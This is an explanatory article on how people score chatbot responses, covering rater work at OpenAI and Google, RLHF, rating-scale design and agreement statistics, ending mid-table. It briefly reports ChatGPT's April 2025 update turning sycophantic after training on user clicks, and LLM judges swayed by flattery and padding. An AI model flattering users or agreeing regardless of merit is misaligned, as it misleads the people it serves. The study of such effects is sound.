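# Human scoring of AI responses: the work, the consistency of the scores and the effects on raters

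## What raters do and what their scores are used for

Raters are paid to read answers written by AI systems and judge their quality, usually by scoring each answer on a fixed scale. The companies that build these systems use the scores to find out how good a model is and to train its next version. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have people review some of their users' conversations. Confidentiality agreements cover much of the work, and outsiders know about it mainly from leaked documents, interviews with raters and the developers' own research papers.

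### One task at OpenAI

Project Lily is OpenAI's internal name for a programme in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. A reporter at the news site 404 Media saw the programme's instruction guides, Slack channels and rating system. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes a three-stage job.

Raters pick a task from a dashboard. Each task shows a prompt that a user typed into ChatGPT, sometimes with the whole conversation around it. The username isn't shown, but there may be a "user memories summary", which describes what the user has used the chatbot for before and perhaps where they live. The rater reads the prompt, writes down what they believe the user is asking ChatGPT to do, and then rates and critiques a set of responses that ChatGPT generated. OpenAI filters the conversations for personal information beforehand. The filter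 makes mistakes, so raters are told to escalate any task that still contains such information. They also escalate tasks that raise a safety concern.

The summary that raters write midway through the task lets somebody else see whether they have misread the prompt. A rater who has misread it will score every response against the wrong request.

Raters judge ChatGPT's responses against guides, a job that one rater called "very rote". According to one of the guides, "an excellent response should understand the user's intent" and give useful, accurate help in a clear, natural and suitably warm style. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) lists "AI-speak", condescension, emojis and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them whatever the merits) as faults that raters check for. ChatGPT must also not pose as a person,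 so a sentence that starts "as a chef, I like to" fails, although "I found some information" is acceptable.

Nearly all such work has the same parts. An *item* is a prompt and one response to it. A *criterion* is a quality that the rater scores separately, such as tone or sycophancy. The *rating scale* is the fixed, ordered set of scores a rater may give, such as 1 to 5. An *anchor* is a description or example of what a point on the scale means, such as the guide's account of an excellent response. Some projects instead use *pairwise comparison*, in which the rater picks the better of two responses. OpenAI is the *developer* here. Developers often use a *vendor*, a company that hires or contracts raters on their behalf. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed three contractors on various OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for a vendor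 called Mercor. Another layer of contractors reviews the raters' work.

Readers can question both the reliability and the validity of a published score. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between items rather than the rater or chance. If a cook weighs a dozen apples twice and each apple gives the same reading both times, the spread in the readings comes from the apples, but if one apple reads 150 grams and then 190, much of the spread comes from the scale. *Validity* is whether the scores measure what people say they measure. If a teacher gives a spelling test and reports the marks as skill at writing stories, the marks are not valid for that purpose, even if the teacher marked every word correctly.

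Project Lily's guide asks for accurate help, but raters do not grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, according to Tech Times UK, which infers that separate teams handle it. A warm, well-organised answer with a subtle error could therefore get a high score from every rater. The scores would be consistent and might measure tone fairly, but they would be poor evidence that ChatGPT had its facts right.

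### Measuring a model and changing it

When a developer uses scores for evaluation, it averages the scores given to the responses of one or more models and compares the results. This does not change the models. When it uses scores for training, it feeds them into a procedure that adjusts the model to produce more of what raters scored highly.

The best-known procedure of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters first score or rank a collection of responses. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what score a rater would give a new response. The chatbot generates many responses, the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to produce more responses like those that score well. Raters' habits therefore influence the scoring of responses that no person reads.

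The same rater error has different effects in evaluation and training. If raters score long answers too highly, an evaluation will make a wordy model look better than it is, while training on those scores will make the model wordier.

OpenAI had a problem of this kind with an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, according to the company's explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Before a release, people at OpenAI try the model out informally in what they call "vibe checks". The April update also added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that such clicks can favour agreeable responses, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Because the clicks came from users rather than paid raters, who work to instructions, the case isn't evidence that raters share this preference.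 It does show that training can push a model towards a preference that is consistent in the feedback, whoever gives it.

Google describes its own raters' work entirely as evaluation. In December 2024 it was criticized for having contractors score Gemini's answers on subjects they did not know. Its spokesperson, named by Android Authority as Shira McNamara, replied that raters do many kinds of task and comment on style and format as well as content. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* also quotes Google's statement that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms", but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army* reports that Google gave The Guardian much the same answer in 2025, this time with the words "algorithms or models".

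Raters describe the job in different ways. Ricardo Levario, a former schoolteacher who worked on Google's products at the vendor GlobalLogic, often graded and rewrote AI responses or drafted detailed instructions for training, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). Dr Harbin, who worked on Gemini, compared the task to marking a school paper that the pupil had plagiarised from the internet. "The robot requires a lot of training," she told The Christian Science Monitor in June 2024. Another GlobalLogic rater, quoted in The Guardian and cited by Tangermann, said they had "no idea where it was going, how it was being used".

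These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Google's sentence is about ratings, whereas a rewritten response is a worked example that a developer can train on without any score. The word "directly" also allows for the usual indirect use of scores, in which engineers see poor ones, change the model and have raters score it again. Raters don't see what happens to their scores, so their belief that they are training Gemini is good evidence of what managers told them but weak evidence of what Google does with them. Only Google's own records could settle how Google uses the scores.

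### From scored translations to written criteria

People scored the output of machines long before chatbots existed. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee that advised the US government on machine translation, published an experiment in which readers scored translated Russian sentences for intelligibility on a nine-point scale. Search companies later built large workforces to judge search results, and this work continues alongside the scoring of AI responses. A report on data workers by CWA, an American union, quotes a search quality rater who works on Google products at the vendor Telus and a worker at GlobalLogic who judges AI writing.

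*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an OpenAI paper by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, describes the procedure that brought human scoring into the making of chatbots. It introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. For each prompt, a rater saw several responses and scored the overall quality of each from 1 to 7. The rater also answered yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or contained made-up facts. Then the rater ranked the responses from best to worst, with ties allowed.

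Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on raters' rankings and used the 1-to-7 scores for evaluation. Raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, and the team split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine responses yielded 36 comparisons. The same small group of raters therefore supplied both the training data for the reward model and part of the evidence that the language model had improved. As a check, the team also brought in raters who had produced no training data. On OpenAI's test prompts, raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

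By July 2023 the work had grown from dozens of people to thousands. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reported that contractors at Appen and Accenture were hurriedly reviewing large numbers of responses from Bard, as Google then called its chatbot.

The larger change since then is in what raters work from. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people in the trade for The Verge, an American technology site, and the feature is available in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Dzieza reports that chatbots trained on general ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming dependable, and developers began to worry that progress would stall. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. Financial analysis and advertising copy had no such test, so developers set out to create one, and have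 paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down, point by point, what counts as doing a job well.

The industry calls such a list of criteria a rubric, and different people do different parts of the work around it. Some write rubrics. Others score the rubrics, use them to score a chatbot's responses, or write the ideal response that a rubric describes. Others look for requests that the model cannot yet handle, so that new rubrics can be written for them.

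One of Dzieza's interviewees, a former journalist who goes by Katya, joined a Mercor project in which several hundred people made up questions a user might ask, wrote ideal answers and explained in detail what made them ideal. Each task took hours. Nobody told her whose model she was working on, and managers spoke only of "the client". On her next project, which was more like Project Lily, she judged conversations between a chatbot and real users on criteria such as tone and how well the chatbot had followed instructions.

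Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California, used a rubric to review anonymised chats from products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT for Outlier, a platform that Scale AI owns. In Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025), she gives the example of a user who wants a cover letter for a particular job. Partika checks that the letter uses the experience named in the job description, that its grammar is correct and that its tone suits a cover letter. If the user asks about Hamlet's soliloquy, she judges whether the response's interpretation fits current thinking about the play. If the question is about science or mathematics, she looks up the answer. Her brief is wider than Project Lily's, so a 4 out of 5 on one project would not mean the same thing as a 4 out of 5 on the other.

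Rubrics replace one overall impression with many small decisions, most of which are easier to make and to check. The person who writes the rubric still has to judge what a good legal brief, for example, contains, and any quality they leave out will not affect the score.

### Who the raters are

Nobody publishes a count of raters. The available figures come from vendors, a union organiser, reporters and one leaked document.

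| Date | Group | Number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Workers at GlobalLogic, the Google vendor | 1,800 | Fraizer |
| May 2025 | Raters at GlobalLogic | about 1,400 | Fraizer |
| May 2025 | AI workers for Google at seven to ten contractors | up to 12,000, an organiser's estimate | Fraizer |
| 2025, whole year | Contractors hired by Mercor | 30,000, from the company | Fortune (2026) |
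| March 2026 | Professionals working through Mercor in a week | about 30,000, from the company | 凤凰网 |
| March 2026 | Graduates on Scale AI's books | over 700,000, from the company | 凤凰网 |
| September 2026 | Raters on Project Lily | hundreds | Cox |
| September 2026 | Contractors on OpenAI projects | can exceed 10,000, from an internal document | Cox |

These figures shouldn't be added together, and they support only a rough estimate of tens of thousands of workers at any one time. Scale AI's figure describes a pool of people it can call on, many of whom may have no work in a given month. Mercor gives the same number for a year's hiring and for a week's activity, and one may be a loose restatement of the other. People also work for several vendors, and many record speech, describe video clips or write prompts and never score a response.

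The raters who appear in news reports are mostly educated and mostly short of other work, but reporters can only interview people who are willing to talk, and most of these reporters were writing about the United States. GlobalLogic's raters are based in the United States, as were 80 per cent of the contractors Mercor hired in 2025, according to Fortune. When Levario joined GlobalLogic in May 2023, the company was recruiting teachers as "super raters". Most super raters had a master's degree or a doctorate, and they did the same kind of work as the generalists for somewhat higher pay. Outlier has sought to recruit journalists, and Nieman Lab also found advertisements for fact-checkers in Thai, Hindi, Swedish and Canadian French.

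By October 2026, a wider range of people were doing this work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes raters who are laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers, people with new advanced degrees and people with full-time jobs who rate in the evenings, with pay of up to $150 an hour for some specialists. Lawyers, investment bankers and programmers find this work through Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1. Futurism mentions a video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor. One recent advertisement in Dzieza's feature was for an expert in the humour of North American teenagers who could explain the jokes in clear and logical language.

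Raters with a degree may still have to score answers on subjects they don't know. Tangermann reports that GlobalLogic raters without special expertise had to verify answers on astrophysics, architecture and medicine, and that one of them worked on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Engadget reported that Google responded to the same complaint in December 2024 by saying it asks raters to score only the parts they understand, which might be only the formatting.

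## How the scale and the instructions shape a score

The designer of a rating task decides how many points the scale has, what the points mean, how many scores each response gets and whether the rater sees other responses beside it. All of these choices can change the scores, and some can change which model ranks higher.

### Order without equal steps

Scores from 1 to 5 are *ordinal*, meaning they put responses in order without giving the distances between them. Race placings are ordinal too, since the runner in second place may have finished a second or a minute ahead of the runner in third.

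Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a scale of this kind in *PsychAgent* to compare three AI counsellors. In their guide, a 1 is clearly poor, a 2 weak, a 3 acceptable, a 4 good with no major problems, and a 5 very good with several clear strengths. The step from 2 to 3 is the difference between weak and acceptable, while the step from 4 to 5 adds strengths to a counsellor that was already good. Both steps add one point, but nothing in the guide makes them equally large improvements.

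An average treats the gaps between neighbouring points on the scale as equal. Suppose model A gets scores of 4, 4 and 4, and model B gets 3, 3 and 5. A wins with an average of 4 to B's 3.67. Now suppose that a very good response is far more useful to users than a good one, so the top category is numbered 7 instead of 5. The order of the categories and the raters' judgements haven't changed, but B now wins with an average of 4.33. Most real comparisons depend less on the numbering. If A has a larger share of its scores than B at or above each point past the lowest, A wins however the points are numbered, as long as they stay in order.

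Researchers usually average the scores anyway. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes such scores as ordinal but suitable, once aggregated, for statistical methods that assume equal steps between scores. Aggregating cancels out some of the raters' individual errors, but it can't make the step from 4 to 5 the same size as the step from 2 to 3.

### The number of points

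Raters using a scale with few points have to give some responses of different quality the same score, while those using a scale with many points may be unable to make such fine distinctions consistently. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) review earlier research on people rating machine-written text and report that it tended to find more consistent scores with fine scales than with coarse or yes-or-no ones.

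Their own study, from January 2026, compared human raters with LLM judges, which are language models used as raters. Twelve graduate students, six women and six men, each scored the same 150 items once on each of three scales (0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100). The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, or standard test sets, covering qualities such as the truth of an answer, the toxicity of a sentence and the quality of a summary. The students did the rounds about a week or more apart, with the items in a new random order each time. Six language models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same items on the same scales.

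The agreement figures below are intraclass correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement. The last column gives the average difference between the human and LLM scores as a share of the whole scale.

| Scale | Reliability of the human panel | Agreement between the human and LLM averages | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

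People and LLM judges agreed with each other best on the 0-to-5 scale, though the 0-to-100 scale came close. The reliability of the human scores hardly differed between scales, but it was calculated for the average of twelve raters, which is much steadier than one person's score. By the usual formula, a single rater's reliability would be about 0.65 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.57 on the 0-to-10 scale and 0.63 on the 0-to-100 scale.

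The drop in reliability on the 0-to-10 scale came largely from the men. The reliability of the six men as a group fell from 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.836, while the women's stayed at 0.93. In a group that small, one or two people using the scale oddly could cause such a drop, so it is weak evidence against ten-point scales and even weaker evidence about men in general.

A larger limitation is that Li and colleagues allowed fractions. A student using the 0-to-5 scale could write 3.7, making nearly as fine a distinction as on the 0-to-100 scale. The study therefore tested the range of the numbers, not how many choices a rater has. A form that accepts only whole numbers might give quite different results.

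The best range also varied with the task. People and LLM judges agreed best on a 0 to 10 scale for MT-Bench, whose open-ended questions are the closest of the six benchmarks to ordinary chatbot use, and on a 0 to 100 scale for a benchmark of sentence similarity. As the range grew, the human panel became more reliable on summaries but less reliable on MT-Bench. Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, and all the raters were graduate students, who may score differently from paid raters. The results don't justify a general rule that 0 to 5 is best.

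A developer that changes its scale between two releases can't simply rescale the old scores and compare them with the new ones, because a model that gives a response 4 out of 5 won't necessarily give it about 80 out of 100. The LLM judges' scores did carry over from scale to scale on a benchmark of moral choices, with an average agreement of 0.96, but on MT-Bench the average agreement was 0.74.

### What the midpoint means

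A scale from 1 to 5 has a middle score, 3, but a whole-number scale from 0 to 5 has six points and no middle, so the rater has to choose a score in the lower or upper half.

If a scale has a midpoint, raters need to know what it means. Without a label, one rater may use 3 for a mediocre response and another for a response they couldn't judge. A label can settle this, but the one Yang and colleagues chose includes both meanings. In their guide, a 3 means "acceptable, unremarkable, or insufficient evidence". A counsellor who handled a client's distress in a middling way and a counsellor whose client showed no distress could both get a 3 for perception, the criterion that covers understanding a client's emotions. Nobody who sees only the scores can tell these cases apart. A separate "cannot judge" option would have distinguished them, but some scores would then be missing.

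Another common label is "average", which Li and colleagues used for scores between 2.1 and 3.0 on MT-Bench. The label doesn't specify which responses to compare against, so a rater who has spent a month scoring a weak model will have a lower average in mind than one who has been scoring a strong model.

None of these teams had raters score the same responses with and without a midpoint label, so the size of the label's effect is unknown, though there is reason for caution.

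### Anchors and examples

The evidence that anchors matter is better, and part of it comes from machine translation. WMT, an annual conference in the field, runs a competition in which people judge the systems' output. In 2022 its organisers added more descriptive labels to their scale from 0 to 100, and agreement between raters rose, according to *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024).

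Worked examples can change scores a lot, at least with LLM judges. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) had language models score summaries from SummEval, a collection in which experts rated the output of 16 summarising systems from 1 to 5. The experts had given 88 per cent of the summaries a 5 for fluency. With instructions alone, four models from Google and OpenAI gave a 5 to between 0 and 3 per cent. When the researchers added four summaries with the experts' scores to the instructions, the models gave a 5 to between 58 and 68 per cent.

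The models were given different information about how generous the experts had been, while the summaries and the general task stayed the same. A new human rater who has only a written description of a 5 also lacks this information, and a few scored examples would supply it. However, people may respond to it less strongly than these models did, and an example also passes on the habits of whoever scored it, including any excessive generosity.

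Raters given strict instructions can still give mostly high scores. Yang and colleagues told their raters to treat 3 as the default, to require clear evidence for a 4 or a 5, and to use 5 sparingly. Two graduate students with training in psychology and one LLM judge, Gemini 3, then scored 522 dialogues on four criteria. Depending on the rater, 78.8 to 81.7 per cent of the scores were 4 or 5. The scores alone don't show whether the raters drifted from the guide or most of the dialogues really were good.

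### When most scores are near the top

Scores bunched at the top of a scale produce a *ceiling effect*, in which a response that deserves more than the top score can't get it. Fluency in SummEval is a severe case. The experts' scores were 5 for fluency 88 per cent of the time, and 89 per cent of the time for consistency, which measures whether the summary matches the facts of the article. Only 25 per cent of their scores were 5 for coherence, which measures how well the summary fits together.

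Fluency scores in SummEval average about 4.8 and coherence scores about 3.5. A new system that received the top score of 5 on both would beat the old average by about 1.5 points on coherence but only about 0.2 on fluency, however much better its prose was.

If two strong models each get a 5 on 88 of 100 prompts, and their weaker responses are scattered at random, both will get a 5 on about 77 of the prompts. On those 77, one model's response may be adequate and the other's superb, but the scores are equal. The comparison depends on the remaining 23 prompts, and mostly on which model fell short of a 5 more often. The scale then works as a count of failures, which is useful for deciding whether a model is safe to release but poor for telling which of two good models is better.

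A ceiling also makes careless rating hard to detect. A rater who gave every summary a 5 for consistency without reading it would match the experts 89 per cent of the time. In a study by Calderon and colleagues, Mistral, a small model, gave a 5 for consistency to 97 per cent of summaries. It was the only one of six LLM judges to pass their test for replacing a human on that criterion, even though its scores had almost no correlation with the experts'.

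Comparisons can still be useful when scores are high. Yang and colleagues' two human raters and their LLM judge all ranked the three counsellors in the same order. One rater's averages were 4.30, 3.94 and 3.74, far enough below 5 to leave room for differences between the counsellors. If two models both average 4.8, the scores no longer separate them, and the designer can write harder prompts, split the top category into finer grades or ask raters to compare the responses directly.

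### One overall score or one for each criterion

A single overall score is quick to give, but it leaves the rater to decide how much each quality counts. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) examines those decisions. Raters gave responses overall scores and marked ten types of error, and a statistical model estimated how much each type contributed to the overall scores. Six types made a difference, and refusing to answer counted most. Factual errors and inconsistency counted for less than their importance would suggest. Training a model on such scores will push it harder to avoid refusals than to avoid mistakes.

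Separate scores should fix this if raters can keep the criteria separate. The same paper tested whether they can by showing some raters a response that the model had written for a different prompt. Such a response deserves a low score for relevance, but the swap does not change its fluency or the truth of its statements. Raters still let the poor fit affect their judgement on criteria that had nothing to do with the prompt. The paper suggests that raters form an early impression of the whole response, which then influences each separate judgement.

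Six scores on a form may therefore contain much less than six pieces of information, but they are still useful. In SummEval, separate scores show that ratings for fluency and consistency were clustered at the top of the scale while those for coherence were not, which an overall score would have hidden. Separate scores also show where the instructions are weak. Yang and colleagues' two human raters agreed most about intervention, which covers whether the counsellor's advice was suitable and usable, and least about perception, so the anchors for perception need more work if that quality matters.

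The evidence supports scoring criteria separately when someone will use the separate scores, and treating the scores with some suspicion when a rater gives a 4 on every criterion. It doesn't support adding up the scores as though each were an independent measurement.

### Scoring alone or side by side

Pairwise comparison avoids several of the problems above. Raters don't have to decide what a 4 means, a generous rater and a strict one can make the same choice, and raters can still pick the better of two excellent responses that might both get the top score on a scale.

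Comparisons show which response is better but not how good either one is. A model can win 70 per cent of its comparisons because it is excellent or because its opponent is terrible, and a rater who sees two dangerous answers still picks one of them. A fixed scale can record that both are dangerous and, within the limits of ordinal scores, roughly how large the gap between two answers is. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of responses. Nine InstructGPT responses, for example, made 36 pairs.

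Translation researchers have switched between scoring and ranking. According to Kocmi and colleagues, WMT began in 2006 with separate scores for meaning and fluency. It changed to ranking in 2008 because ranking took less effort and raters agreed more, then returned to scores in 2017, this time from 0 to 100.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected two kinds of ratings for the same chatbot responses: scores from 1 to 7 for single responses, and comparisons between pairs, in which raters could answer "equal". For 500 pairs, the researchers checked whether the response with the higher score had also won the comparison. The two methods gave the same result for 40.6 per cent of pairs. For another 45 per cent, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. For 14.2 per cent, they gave opposite winners.

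Bansal and colleagues found that scores and direct comparisons disagreed about 60 per cent of the time, which they call an inconsistency problem. Most of these disagreements involved ties, which a seven-point scale produces easily. About 80 per cent of the human scores were above 4, and 40.8 per cent of the pairs had equal scores, whereas raters who compared the responses directly called 30.9 per cent equal. Direct comparison separated some responses that had been given equal scores.

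Ordinary disagreement between people also accounts for much of the mismatch between scores and comparisons. When everyone used comparison, a fourth rater agreed with the majority of three others 62.7 per cent of the time, counting half a match when only one side said "equal". Counted the same way, scores agreed with comparisons about 63 per cent of the time. On this rough test, changing the method affected the results no more than changing the rater did.

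The researchers' other experiment is harder to dismiss, because the method of judging changed the result of a comparison between models. They trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, using GPT-3.5 to produce both because they had too few human judgements. A small chatbot called Alpaca then wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected one response per prompt. Human raters judged the selected responses against those of an older OpenAI model.

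When the raters compared responses side by side, Alpaca without selection won 33.9 per cent of the time. Selection by the score-trained reward model raised this to 39.2 per cent, and selection by the comparison-trained one to 45.1 per cent. When the raters scored each response alone, the score-trained model gained 5 points and the comparison-trained one 4.3 points. Training on comparisons therefore looks better than training on scores only when raters judge the responses side by side. Even with all 553 prompts, chance could move a win rate by about four points either way, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact figures.

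Raters' explanations suggest why comparing two responses and scoring each separately can give different results. For one pair, the people who compared the responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while the people who scored them separately marked the dense one down heavily for its density and for not following the instructions. For another pair, raters gave the denser response a higher score but chose the other, more accurate one when they compared them. Seeing two responses together draws raters' attention to the differences between them, which may not be what matters most in either.

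Studies of LLM judges disagree on whether comparing responses works better than scoring them one at a time, but two favour comparison. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (2024) reports that models' direct scores differed from people's, even after statistical correction, and that rankings built from pairwise comparisons came closer. In *MaRGen* (2025), an LLM judge scored 20 market research reports one at a time and put most of them between 6.5 and 8.25, too close together to be of much use.

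By contrast, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested LLM judges on responses with added features such as an assertive tone, padding or flattery. The judges were told to consider only whether a response did what the prompt asked. The added features swayed them more when they compared two responses than when they scored one, and they avoided calling a tie even when the two were equally good. These results can all be true because comparison makes a judge more sensitive to differences, including the ones it should ignore. A separate test is needed to show whether human raters react to flattery in the same way.

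Some forms combine the methods by asking how much better the preferred response is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called it "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better", which is little more than the half expected by chance. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the strength of a preference is worth recording and that slight preferences deserve less weight.

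### Marking errors before giving a score

Translation researchers have also changed what raters do before they choose a number. In *Error Span Annotation*, which Kocmi and colleagues introduced in 2024, the rater first highlights every faulty part of a translation and labels each one minor, for an error in grammar or style, or major, for a change of meaning. The rater marks omissions with a separate tag, then scores the passage from 0 to 100 with the highlights still on the screen.

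In one of the paper's examples, the German translation of a list of vegetables turns chard into lard and collards into cabbages, and the rater gave it 17. The translation of another passage, about entering "the burrata dimension", uses a German verb for entering data instead of one for going in, and it got 70.

The method sits between two older ones. In the cheaper one, raters give a score from 0 to 100 without marking errors. In the more expensive one, called MQM, trained specialists mark each error, assign it to a category and grade its severity. A formula then calculates the total, taking off five points for each major error and one for each minor error. This penalises length. A passage with two major errors scores −10, and the same passage printed twice scores −20, although the translation is no worse.

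Kocmi and colleagues tested their method, Error Span Annotation, on 12 translation systems and one human translation, all from English into German. They hired bilingual speakers and translators to use it, and specialists for a new round of MQM. They used WMT's existing MQM results as the standard. Error Span Annotation and the new round of MQM each put 94.9 per cent of the pairs of systems in the same order as the standard. Existing scores from the cheaper method matched that order less often. Error Span Annotation was between 23 and 32 per cent faster than MQM, depending on how the researchers averaged the times, and it didn't need specialists.

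The highlights omit some of what the raters noticed. Kocmi and colleagues damaged some translations by replacing a few words with random ones. Raters using Error Span Annotation gave the damaged version a lower score 86 per cent of the time but highlighted the damage only 56 per cent of the time. The team also ran the method twice with different people. The second group marked more errors per passage than the first (1.00 against 0.45) but gave slightly higher scores (84.5 against 81.8). Scores calculated from the highlights alone ranked the systems less accurately than the raters' own scores did.

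Kocmi and colleagues' experiment only partly tests their method's central idea, that marking errors first makes the score that follows more accurate. Their scores without marking came from different raters in an earlier WMT campaign, so the difference in quality could be due to the raters as well as the method. A direct test would have had similar raters score the same passages without marking errors. The experiment also covered only one pair of languages.

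WMT's organisers adopted Error Span Annotation for the conference's main human evaluation later in 2024. Adapting it to chatbots would take more than a new form, because translators can check each phrase against the original text and many chatbot responses have no such text. For example, a rater without medical training who reads an answer about chemotherapy can highlight a clumsy sentence and still miss a wrong dose.

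## How agreement between raters is measured

Researchers who publish human scores usually report how closely the raters agreed, because a score that depends heavily on who gave it is weak evidence about the response. There are half a dozen common statistics for this, and the choice between them can make agreement on the same scores look poor or good.

Suppose two raters, A and B, score the same ten responses from 1 to 5.

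| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Rater B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Gap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

### Counting matches

*Exact agreement* is the share of items to which both raters give the same score. Here it is five out of ten, or 0.50. *Agreement within one point* also counts scores one point apart as matches. Here it is 1.00, because A and B never differ by more than that.

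Neither figure corrects for agreement by chance. Someone who gave every response a 4 without reading any of them would match rater A exactly on four of the ten responses, and would be within one point of A on nine and of rater B on nine. High agreement within one point is easy to reach when most scores lie between 3 and 5.

### Correcting for chance

*Cohen's kappa* compares two raters' exact agreement with the agreement they would reach by chance if their scores were unrelated. Raters A and B each gave a 5 to three of the ten responses, so if B's scores were shuffled at random, the chance that a given response would get a 5 from both is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. The same calculation gives 0.12 for a pair of 4s, 0.06 for a pair of 3s and 0.01 for a pair of 2s, so the total agreement expected by chance is 0.28.

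The formula is:

κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Po is the exact agreement and Pe is the chance agreement. For A and B, kappa is (0.50 − 0.28) ÷ (1 − 0.28), which is 0.31, so their agreement was 31 per cent of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 1 means two raters always matched, 0 means they matched only as often as shuffled scores would, and a negative value means they matched less often than that.

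This version of kappa counts a 5 and a 4 as a complete disagreement, just like a 5 and a 1. That makes sense for labels with no order, such as "factual error" and "grammar error", but on a rating scale it ignores the size of each disagreement.

*Quadratic-weighted kappa* uses the size, by squaring the gap between the two scores. A gap of one point counts as 1, a gap of two points as 4 and a gap of four points as 16. The formula is:

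weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the raters ÷ average squared gap expected by chance)

Raters A and B differ by one point on five of ten responses and agree on the rest, so their average squared difference is 0.5. If their scores were shuffled, the average would be 1.86, because a 5 would often be paired with a 3 or a 2. The weighted kappa is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 1.86, or 0.73.

Some researchers use linear weights, which count the gap without squaring it. With linear weights, A and B get 0.53. If a paper reports a "weighted kappa" without naming the weights, readers can't tell which kind it used, and the two can give quite different results.

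Squaring gives little weight to small gaps between scores and a lot of weight to large ones, even when they are rare. If rater B had mistakenly given the ninth response a 2 instead of a 5, the quadratic-weighted kappa would fall from 0.73 to 0.33, while the unweighted kappa would fall only from 0.31 to 0.19.

### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

*Krippendorff's alpha*, like kappa, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It differs from kappa mainly in how it estimates chance disagreement. Kappa uses each rater's own distribution of scores, while alpha pools all the raters' scores and measures how much two scores drawn from the pool would differ on average. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing scores. *CLARA* (2026), which describes software for analysing how groups work together, uses alpha instead of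 the intraclass correlation because not every rater had scored every item.

Anyone who calculates alpha must still choose how to weight disagreements of different sizes. If every mismatch counts the same, the alpha for A and B is 0.34. If each mismatch is weighted by the square of the difference between the two scores, it is 0.74. The ordinal version, which measures the distance between two points on the scale by how many of the raters' scores lie between them, gives 0.77.

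The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, comes closest to measuring reliability itself. Li and colleagues, who compared the three scoring ranges, treat each score as the sum of the overall average, an amount for the item, an amount for the rater and a remainder. The ICC is the variation due to items divided by the total variation. For A and B, the variation due to items is about 0.76 and all other variation is about 0.25, so the ICC is 0.75.

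The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) comes in several versions. An important difference between them is how they treat *severity*, a rater's stable tendency to score lower than others do. The absolute-agreement version counts differences in severity as error, while the consistency version leaves them out. Pearson's correlation, which measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, also leaves them out.

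Suppose rater B had scored every response one point lower. Pearson's correlation between the raters would stay at 0.74, although they would now give the same score to only two responses in ten. The absolute-agreement ICC would fall from 0.75 to 0.47 and the quadratic-weighted kappa from 0.73 to 0.44. Li and colleagues preferred the ICC to Pearson's correlation for this reason. The shift doesn't change the models' ranking if both raters score every model, because it lowers all the models' scores equally. But if A scores one model and B scores the other, B's model looks a point worse than it is.

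*k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) cites a 1973 proof that the ICC and the quadratic-weighted kappa are equivalent, though they differ slightly in small samples like this one.

### Why the same scores give different results

| Statistic | Result for A and B | How it counts a one-point gap | Corrects for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0.50 | As a complete miss | No |
| Agreement within one point | 1.00 | As a match | No |
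| Unweighted kappa | 0.31 | As a complete miss | Yes |
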